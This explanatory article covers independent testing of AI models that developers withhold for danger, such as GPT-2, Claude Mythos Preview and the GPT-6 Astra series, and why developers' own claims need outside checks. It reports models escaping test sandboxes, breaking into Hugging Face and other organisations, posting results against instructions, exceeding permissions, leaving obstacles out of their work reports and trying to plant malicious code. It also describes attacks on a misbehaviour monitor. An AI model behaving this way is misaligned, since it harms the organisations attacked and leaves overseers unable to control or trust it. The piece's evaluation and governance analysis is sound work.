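# Independent testing of dangerous capabilities in AI models that developers withhold

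## What it means to withhold a model, and when developers have done it

An AI developer withholds a model when it announces or uses the model without offering it to the public, though a few chosen partners may still have access. Developers normally release their models because they earn money by selling access, and they tend to give a reason when they don't. Several times since 2019, they have cited danger. OpenAI did so in February 2019 for GPT-2, which wrote passable news stories, and Anthropic did so in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and writes the code to attack them.

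In such an announcement, the developer claims that the model has a dangerous capability, meaning that it can do something that would cause serious harm if someone misused it or if the model acted on its own. The main example in 2026 has been breaking into computer networks. This is a factual claim, which tests could show to be right, wrong or exaggerated. Whether the developer should release the model is a separate question, and the answer can change even if the model doesn't, for instance because the developer has built better safeguards.

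Much of what the public learns about a new model's dangers comes from its system card, the document in which the developer reports its tests of the model. System cards are long, and the one for Mythos Preview has 244 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics from medical advice and invented facts to the company's own internal use of the model, and includes sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research. The developer still decides what goes into the card. An independent evaluator is a person or body that tests a model, does not work for its developer and can publish an unwelcome result. Many outsiders with access meet only part of this definition. For example, a firm that tries out a model under contract has access and employs its own staff, but may not be free to publish its results.

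### Flaws, attacks and versions

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could abuse, and an exploit is working code that does so. Finding a vulnerability does not automatically produce an exploit. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* gives examples from Anthropic's announcement. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit for it. Flaws like these are called zero-days because the software's maker does not yet know about them and so has had no days to fix them.

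Some reported flaws, called false positives, are not real, and someone has to spend time finding that out. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, recalled that AI-generated security reports were obviously wrong or poor until their quality improved abruptly in early 2026.

One model name can also cover several checkpoints, which are versions the developer saves during training. These can differ in ability and behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls them snapshots. Most of its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, but some come from earlier snapshots and some from a "helpful only" version without safeguards. An earlier version escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Anthropic reports that the final version misbehaves less often, so anyone describing the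 escape needs to specify the checkpoint.

These difficulties mostly disappear with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run it. Two testers can then be sure they are testing the same model, but the developer cannot take it back after release.

### Four ways of holding a model back

In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions of a model first, then the full model if nothing goes wrong. Outsiders can test each version, predict how the next will perform, and check the prediction when that version is released.

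Under partner-only access, a developer gives the full model only to selected organisations. These partners can observe directly what the model does, but everyone else has to rely on what the partners and the developer are willing and free to disclose.

A developer can also sell a public version with safeguards alongside a restricted version with fewer. Anthropic has done this since June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations get. The underlying model is the same, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a Fable 5 user makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Public access to Fable 5 helps outside testers for most purposes, but it helps much less with testing dangerous capabilities, because a tester who asks for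 an exploit may be measuring Opus 4.8.

The most complete form of withholding is internal use only, where only the developer's staff use the model. The clearest case is "Model 2", which Anthropic described in a risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, that it seems to be stronger than Mythos 5, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic explained that it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to sell. So a model can be internal without anyone having judged it too dangerous. But danger can be hard to judge even with full access to a model. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

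The forms can follow one another for a single line of models, and they did in both of the best-known cases.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue almost any opening with about a page of coherent prose, and on familiar topics about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway.

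Many academics who worked on language software disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints a day later, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for the publicity. Most of the critics could not examine the model that they and OpenAI were making claims about.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. (It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, which is why accounts differ.) Before the full release, OpenAI shared the full model with outside researchers. Its August update lists four institutions: Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury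 Institute of International Studies studied use by terrorists and extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software can detect the model's text.

The Cornell group asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, since the public already had one almost as convincing. The Middlebury group, however, showed that GPT-2 could be trained further to generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model.

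When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, with code and weights, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of all threats. The general public had only had the smaller versions for the previous nine months, so this finding does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately. The model may have been harmless, or the delay may have been useful. After the November release, anyone who doubted OpenAI's description of GPT-2 could download the model and check for themselves.

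Developers then did not follow the precedent for years. The engineer Chip Huyen had thought that the staged release was of little use in itself, because others could so easily replicate the work, but that it might be useful as an example. According to The Decoder, the industry instead settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, 2026

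Anthropic broke with that routine on 7 April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it decided to give to defenders first. In testing, the model had found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. The same skill can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic's staff had been using versions of the model since 24 February. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that it ran its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use.

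Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. The *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its terms restrict the partners to using the model for cybersecurity work. Separately, Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies, and used their results in its own risk assessment.

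Two details complicate the explanation that Anthropic withheld the model because it was too dangerous to release. A footnote in the system card says the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks, and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk from the model to be low under those rules. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* also reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangers, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Neither detail shows that the hacking ability was unreal, but they mean that Anthropic acted on judgement rather than a published threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether the decision follows from the rules and test results.

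Graham also forecast that other companies would have models of similar power in six to 18 months, but it seems to have taken less time. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI gave vetted users a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and soon followed it with GPT-5.5-Cyber. In late June, less than three months after Graham spoke, an unnamed source told Axios that the US government had stepped in over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI first offered that model to a small group of partners.

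By then Anthropic had moved to the paired arrangement. It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on 9 June, nine weeks after saying that no existing safeguards were good enough. It soon revoked access to both because of a directive from the US Commerce Department, but updated versions were available by the start of September.

### OpenAI's Astra models and the reports of stronger ones

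A developer may release a model despite giving it a high danger rating, as OpenAI did with its next large model, GPT-6 Astra. In August the company slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its internal risk rules. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity and that it would release the model broadly anyway, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

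On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping within its authorised task and on how it told users about the work it had done, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said OpenAI wants a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models, but that such a model may also exceed its permissions. These concerns were about the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, which had been the concern with Mythos Preview. Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More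 Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This seems related to the fault that kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1. Members of the public can compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 by using both, but they cannot use GPT-6.1, so they cannot tell how much of the fault OpenAI removed.

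A week later, Mills (2026) reported the broadest claim of the year, which no company had announced. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they have released. The sources also said that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently, and that some staff want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist.

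There is also public evidence that these models are strong. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in September OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved a result that settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. There is no comparable public evidence for the claim that staff cannot contain these models, which rests on accounts from people readers cannot identify of tests they have not seen.

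### What the public can and cannot test now

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Model | Who can use it | What the public cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Anyone, since November 2019 | What an immediate release would have led to |
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | How well it finds and exploits flaws |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised users (as of May 2026) | How well they perform on hacking tasks |
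| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anyone for Fable; approved organisations for Mythos | What the shared model does without Fable's safeguards |
| Model 2 | Anthropic's staff | Its improvement over Mythos 5, and its risks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public access | The deception and overstepping that OpenAI found |
| Unnamed stronger models | Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether their developers can control them |

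Some outsiders do get to test restricted models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and documented 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. Such testing can produce findings that reflect badly on a developer, but access depends on an invitation or an agreement, which most people with a stake in the results don't have.

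People who cannot run a withheld model still have to make decisions based on claims about it. A volunteer who maintains widely used software has to decide whether to drop other work and look for flaws before attackers get a similar model. Governments have to decide whether to treat such models like military technology, which could narrow access further, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out in Nature's *Too dangerous to release*. According to the same feature, researchers without access to Mythos can hardly know whether all of Anthropic's fears are well-founded. If people ignore fears that are sound, attackers gain the time that the restriction was supposed to give defenders. Acting on inflated fears, however, lets a handful of companies keep the best tools to themselves for no good reason.

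## Why the developer's own word is not enough

Independent testing matters even if no developer is lying, because people outside a company have to act on its claims but see only the results it chooses to share. The company can gain by making a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. Its staff also make mistakes even when they are trying to be accurate, and a second party may catch errors that they missed or would rather not publish.

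### Other people have to act on the claim

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major American banks to an urgent meeting about it. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), the Bank of Canada met Canada's largest banks for the same reason three days later. None of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to banks, so the bankers had to work out for themselves how the model might affect them.

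Most banks could not try the model. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, said at the end of April that banks took the threat seriously but could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying", as Becker reported for Reuters. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said the model was not causing panic there, according to Starling Insights. Without a test, it was hard to tell whether that calm was justified.

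In a letter dated 7 July, the European Central Bank told banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with models like Mythos, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). A bank writing such a plan has to decide whether to repair flaws faster, replace old systems or hire more people, and the right choice depends on what the model can do to software like the bank's. In July the big British banks still had no date for getting access to Mythos, according to Euronext.

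### The developer chooses which results to show

Anthropic reported that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous best model. A week after the Mythos announcement, computer security specialists Lie and Schneier (2026) complained in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". They did not dispute the successes, but they wanted to know how often the model had been wrong.

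Anthropic had reported that security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its rating of the flaw's severity in 89% of cases. This figure measures agreement about severity among the reports that reached the contractors. It does not include how many false positives the model produced before anyone filtered them. Lie and Schneier added that researchers testing similar models had found that an AI that catches nearly every real bug also reports convincing but imaginary ones in code that is already correct.

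Suppose a model flags 10,000 passages of code and 200 of them contain real flaws. A developer that publishes the best 20 may be telling the truth about each one, but a maintainer would also need to know about the 9,800 false alarms to judge whether the model saves skilled people work or creates more.

A model's results also depend on which software it is tested on. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. Lie and Schneier expected Mythos to do worse on its own with medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up the difference, and Anthropic's engineers lack the specialist knowledge to check. Examples from famous software may therefore overstate what the model can do alone on other software, and they are little evidence of what it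 could do for an expert.

Lie and Schneier wanted independent audits under internationally coordinated rules, mandatory publication of aggregate figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Aggregate figures are totals and rates over all of a model's attempts, including failures, so publishing them would directly address the problem of developers reporting only selected successes. Lie and Schneier did not ask Anthropic to release Mythos widely.

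The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital rights group, had made much the same complaint about GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of possible misuses without a rigorous risk assessment, and it had let a few journalists use the full model while researchers could not. One of the resulting headlines told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. EFF doubted that any single research organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively, and it wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model. (OpenAI later did this for a few institutions.)

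OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it once the maker has had time to fix it. EFF replied that no software maker could fix fake news and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. The comparison fits Mythos better, because someone can fix each flaw the model finds. Lie and Schneier thought Project Glasswing was largely what security researchers had long asked for. Still, disclosing the flaws does not reveal the model's error rate.

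A developer also chooses when to publish. In May 2026, OpenAI celebrated the mathematical results of an unreleased model. It did not disclose until July that it had pulled the same model back over safety concerns, partly because the model had got onto the internet and posted its test results there against instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* puts the delay between the incident and the disclosure at ten weeks or more.

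### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A frightening announcement brings publicity, which many academics suspected OpenAI of wanting in 2019, and it can also influence lawmakers. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who supported OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, welcomed that influence. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he argued that refusing outright to release the model would make more of an impression than promising to release it once better laws were in place. Zelikman wanted laws that would protect the public, but a company could use the same effect to get laws that suit its business.

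Developers also have a commercial reason to understate how dangerous their models are. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in April 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to hold back Mythos until officials had "figured everything out". The government later restricted who could use it, and Anthropic had to wait until the end of June for permission to offer it to trusted American organisations. A developer in this position loses money for as long as officials think its model is dangerous. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had warned in 2025 that companies might pretend their models were safer than they are. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes him as saying that they "do the homework and grade the homework".

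These two motives don't prove that a company acted on either of them, but they don't cancel out. If readers knew that a company always exaggerated, they could discount its claims. When they don't know which motive was stronger, they can't tell whether to adjust those claims up or down.

### The break-ins of July 2026

Critics of the GPT-2 and Mythos announcements suspected the companies of exaggerating a danger. In July 2026, the worry was instead that companies could have kept quiet about one. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three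 organisations during tests.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in a Fortune commentary, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, that the public knew about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Andrew Freedman runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. They pointed out that Boeing does not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural fault may fly, and that public companies do not certify their own accounts. They wanted Congress to create licensed outside verifiers for AI.

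In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had broken in, that the company had told law enforcement, and that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected its tests to the break-in only on 20 July, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If OpenAI had stayed silent, people would have known about the attack but might never have learned whose model carried it out.

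The claim holds up better for Anthropic. Its earliest break-in happened in April, and neither of the two victims it had reached when it disclosed the break-ins had noticed anything. Reporting laws might not have helped. Transformer judged that California's current law may not have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face incident.

### Honest mistakes, and who finds them

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have hidden the break-ins. Its staff believed the test environment had no internet access, and the models were told so, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm it belonged to. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three break-ins by the second day. The evidence was already in those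 records, and for the earliest break-in it had been there for about three months.

OpenAI had also missed a warning. In late May, one of its teams saw models accessing the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much this mattered. Faults like these can make test results unreliable as well as cause harm. A model with unplanned internet access may look up the answers to a test, which makes its score a poor measure of its skill.

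After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had first said that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the models seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. When the team pointed out gaps in the records it had received, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a fuller set.

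METR and Redwood Research each lent an employee to spend three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misbehaviour. The two employees found several new weaknesses. Outsiders will miss things too, but they are less likely to share the assumptions of the people who built the system.

### Objections to outside testing

Giving more people access to a dangerous model creates more places where something can go wrong. That is a good reason to be strict about where testers work and how well the test environment is sealed, but a weak reason to have no outside testers. Anthropic's break-ins all involved an outside partner's test environment, but OpenAI's models started from OpenAI's own systems, so keeping the tests in-house does not remove the risk. Outsiders can also learn a lot without taking a copy of the model away. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises, largely from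 records of what the models had done. Even Zelikman, who wanted OpenAI to withhold GPT-2, thought it should probably lend the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for specific research.

Another objection is that outsiders lack the expertise or the computing power. The shortage of computing power is serious. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. Few university groups could pay that much, which is why funded access matters. METR also had over a thousand very long records to read, and it left much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

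Expertise is a weaker reason to rely on the developer's own testing. Anthropic's staff know their model best, but a specialist in medical devices knows far more about the software that might be attacked. Some checks don't need the withheld model. The security company AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Developers also seem to think outsiders can do useful work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* than for earlier assessments.

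Testing need not delay defence, which some people worry about because attackers may soon have a similar model. Defenders can start repairs while the testers work, and the first results can come quickly. By 15 April, eight days after the announcement, the British government was citing tests by its AI Security Institute, which found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The institute had access to the model, and a tester who first had to negotiate for it would have taken longer. According to Theurer, a lack of access delayed the banks.

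The objection that evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill is harder to answer. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report except the investigation's general scope and terms. METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that these concerns had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions.

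OpenAI's staff may face similar pressure. In October, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Another, Mikita Balesni, feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut METR off, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

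Whoever is right about the firings, an evaluator that needs a developer's permission has a reason to avoid offending that developer. So a reassuring report from the evaluator deserves less weight than an alarming one. It still deserves more weight than the developer's own report, because the developer's staff depend on the company for their jobs. METR also published the terms it worked under, so readers can take them into account. It would be better if developers could not revoke an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding.

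### Evidence for withholding and evidence for acting

Finally, one could object that a cautious developer should not have to prove a model is dangerous before holding it back. This seems right, because a developer that needed proof first would have to release models it had good reason to fear. Howard thought withholding GPT-2 would give people at least a couple of months to prepare before anyone replicated it, and Lie and Schneier took Anthropic's restraint as a sign of seriousness.

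A developer that says it is withholding a model asks much less of others than one that says they must now protect themselves. Withholding a model mostly burdens the developer, which loses sales and can change its mind later, whereas acting on the warning mostly burdens banks, governments and volunteers who maintain software.

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. Suppose a bank would lose $100 million in an attack that it could prevent. If prevention costs $1 million, the bank should pay even if it thinks there is only a 2% chance that the developer is right. If prevention costs $60 million, the chance has to be above 60%. The developer's word might be enough to justify the cheap precaution, but probably not the expensive one. By this standard, Bessent and Powell were right to call a meeting on the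 day of the announcement, since a meeting costs very little. Replacing a bank's old systems costs much more, so it would take stronger evidence to justify.

A developer needs only a reasonable suspicion that a model could do serious harm to hold it back. Everyone else has to decide how to respond, and for that they need to know how often the model succeeds, on what kinds of software, with how much expert help and at what price.

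Partner-only access complicates this because it also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Howard worried that withholding GPT-2 would leave people less able to defend themselves against its misuse, since he thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools. Anthropic's Glasswing partners could use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, while most European banks could not. Lie and Schneier objected that a private company was deciding on its own which critical systems to defend first. A suspicion of danger can justify temporarily withholding a model from the general public, but it doesn't explain why one bank should get the model in April while another is still waiting in July. The waiting bank has good reason to ask for evidence it can check.

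## Turning an announcement into claims that can be tested

Testers can only assess whether a model is "too dangerous to release" by testing specific claims about its abilities. One such claim might be that the model, given the source code of a widely used program and one opening instruction, finds a flaw and writes a working exploit for it in 30 out of 100 attempts. It might also include the conditions and comparisons: each success costs $2,000, one report in ten is a false alarm, the program's normal defences were on, and the best public model succeeds only twice. A bank or a software maintainer could act on these details, and a tester could disprove any that were false.

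### The parts of a danger claim

| Part | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The model completes an attack, such as taking over a server | It only crashes the program, or finds flaws nobody can exploit |
| Independence | Full records show one opening instruction and no later help | An expert chose where to look or repaired the exploit |
| Frequency | Successes are common among all attempts | Successes are rare once testers count the failures |
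| Cost | The whole search costs far less than hiring an expert | The whole search costs about as much as an expert |
| False positives | Outsiders confirm most of a random sample of reports | Outsiders reject most of the sample |
| Defences | The attack works on up-to-date software with its usual protections | It works only with protections off |
| Comparison | The best public model fails with the same tools and budget | A public model does about as well |

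Turning an announcement into testable claims takes particular care because the evidence that a model is good at exploiting flaws can be much stronger than the evidence that it is good at finding them. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because older models were already good at that and the surge in discoveries after April may have come from Anthropic's partners spending more on looking.

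Exploits also differ in what they let an attacker do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's security researchers, gives the technical details behind the April announcement. The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It wrote nearly a dozen exploits that give full control to someone who can already run programs on the machine. This result matters less to a company that mainly fears attacks over the internet than to one that rents out shared computers.

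The same post describes exploits that the model developed with different amounts of human help. No human helped with the FreeBSD exploit after the opening request. For one web browser, the model built the first stage alone, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe. Carlini and colleagues also mention engineers without security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. They do not say how many engineers tried this and got nothing.

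How often a model succeeds depends on what the developer counts as an attempt. In one test, Mythos Preview was run once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and it took full control of ten programs. In another, Anthropic gave it 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked the 40 that looked most promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Its success rate was therefore over 50% for the flaws it chose, but perhaps not much over 20% for all 100.

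Cost figures have a similar problem. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic made a thousand runs for just under $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost around $500 before anyone checked it.

Checking also takes a lot of work. Mozilla explained in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that maintainers can spend a lot of time and effort dealing with a plausible but wrong bug report that someone prompted a model to write with little effort. The false-positive rate also varies with the type of flaw. Anthropic concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a software tool can confirm them almost perfectly. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets the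 wrong person in, so a low false-positive rate for memory errors may not apply to them.

### The 181 Firefox exploits

Anthropic's system card describes the test behind the 181 Firefox exploits, which measured Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, not to find them. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model that managed only two exploits, had already found the flaws, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version of the browser. Testers gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes from the old version and asked it to turn them into an attack that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. It made five attempts per group and succeeded in 181 of the 250 (72.4%). It gained partial control in another 29.

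Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that gives the values from Anthropic's charts. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, called this a total collapse and argued that without the two bugs, Mythos was indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

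That goes too far, because it leaves out the partial successes. Counting those, Mythos Preview still reached 85.2% without the two bugs, against 12.0% for Sonnet. It could usually get partial control but rarely finished the attack. Across both versions of the test, Anthropic found that Mythos could use four different bugs for a full attack and Opus 4.6 only one. The much wider gap of 181 against two is also accurate, but it measures how reliably each model succeeds rather than how many bugs it can use.

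Anthropic also ran the test without the browser's sandbox, which confines code from web pages to a process with few permissions. The sandbox is meant to protect the user's files and other programs even if an attacker takes over that process. An attacker who used one of the 181 exploits against a normal copy of Firefox would still need at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox and take over the user's computer.

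Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, concluded that the result was more a proof of concept than an immediate threat. This seems right about the 181 exploits. But Carlini and colleagues also reported a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. They did not name the browser, because its maker had not yet fixed the flaws. Outsiders therefore had less chance of checking this claim than the less alarming one about the 181 exploits.

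Better evidence about defences came in May from ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and leaves V8's internal sandbox on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview took full control of V8 through 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so through any of the flaws with the same tools, though one succeeded with two when it used its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and guides its work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but the makers of ExploitBench checked the results. The barrier missing from the Firefox test was a different one, and an attacker who gets past V8's sandbox controls roughly one browser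 tab. The results therefore show that the model can beat one of a browser's several defences.

The size of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 also depends on the test. On Firefox, it had about 90 times as many successes. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws that the models attacked with defences off and a two-hour limit, it had about ten times as many, 157 against 15.

Comparisons also go out of date. Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, found flaws about as well as Mythos but exploited far fewer of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. Epoch AI pointed out that some people who thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview were relying on results from an early Mythos checkpoint. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

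### From 198 reports to "thousands" of flaws

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Contractors had checked only 198 reports. Their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of these and was one level off in another 9%. In *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, Tom's Hardware objected that the "thousands" relied on so few manual reviews.

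A small sample can support a good estimate if it is chosen at random, which is how pollsters estimate the views of millions of people from about a thousand. Anthropic's sample was not random, because it sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first. Its researchers acknowledged that their estimate would hold only if the remaining findings turned out like the reviewed ones.

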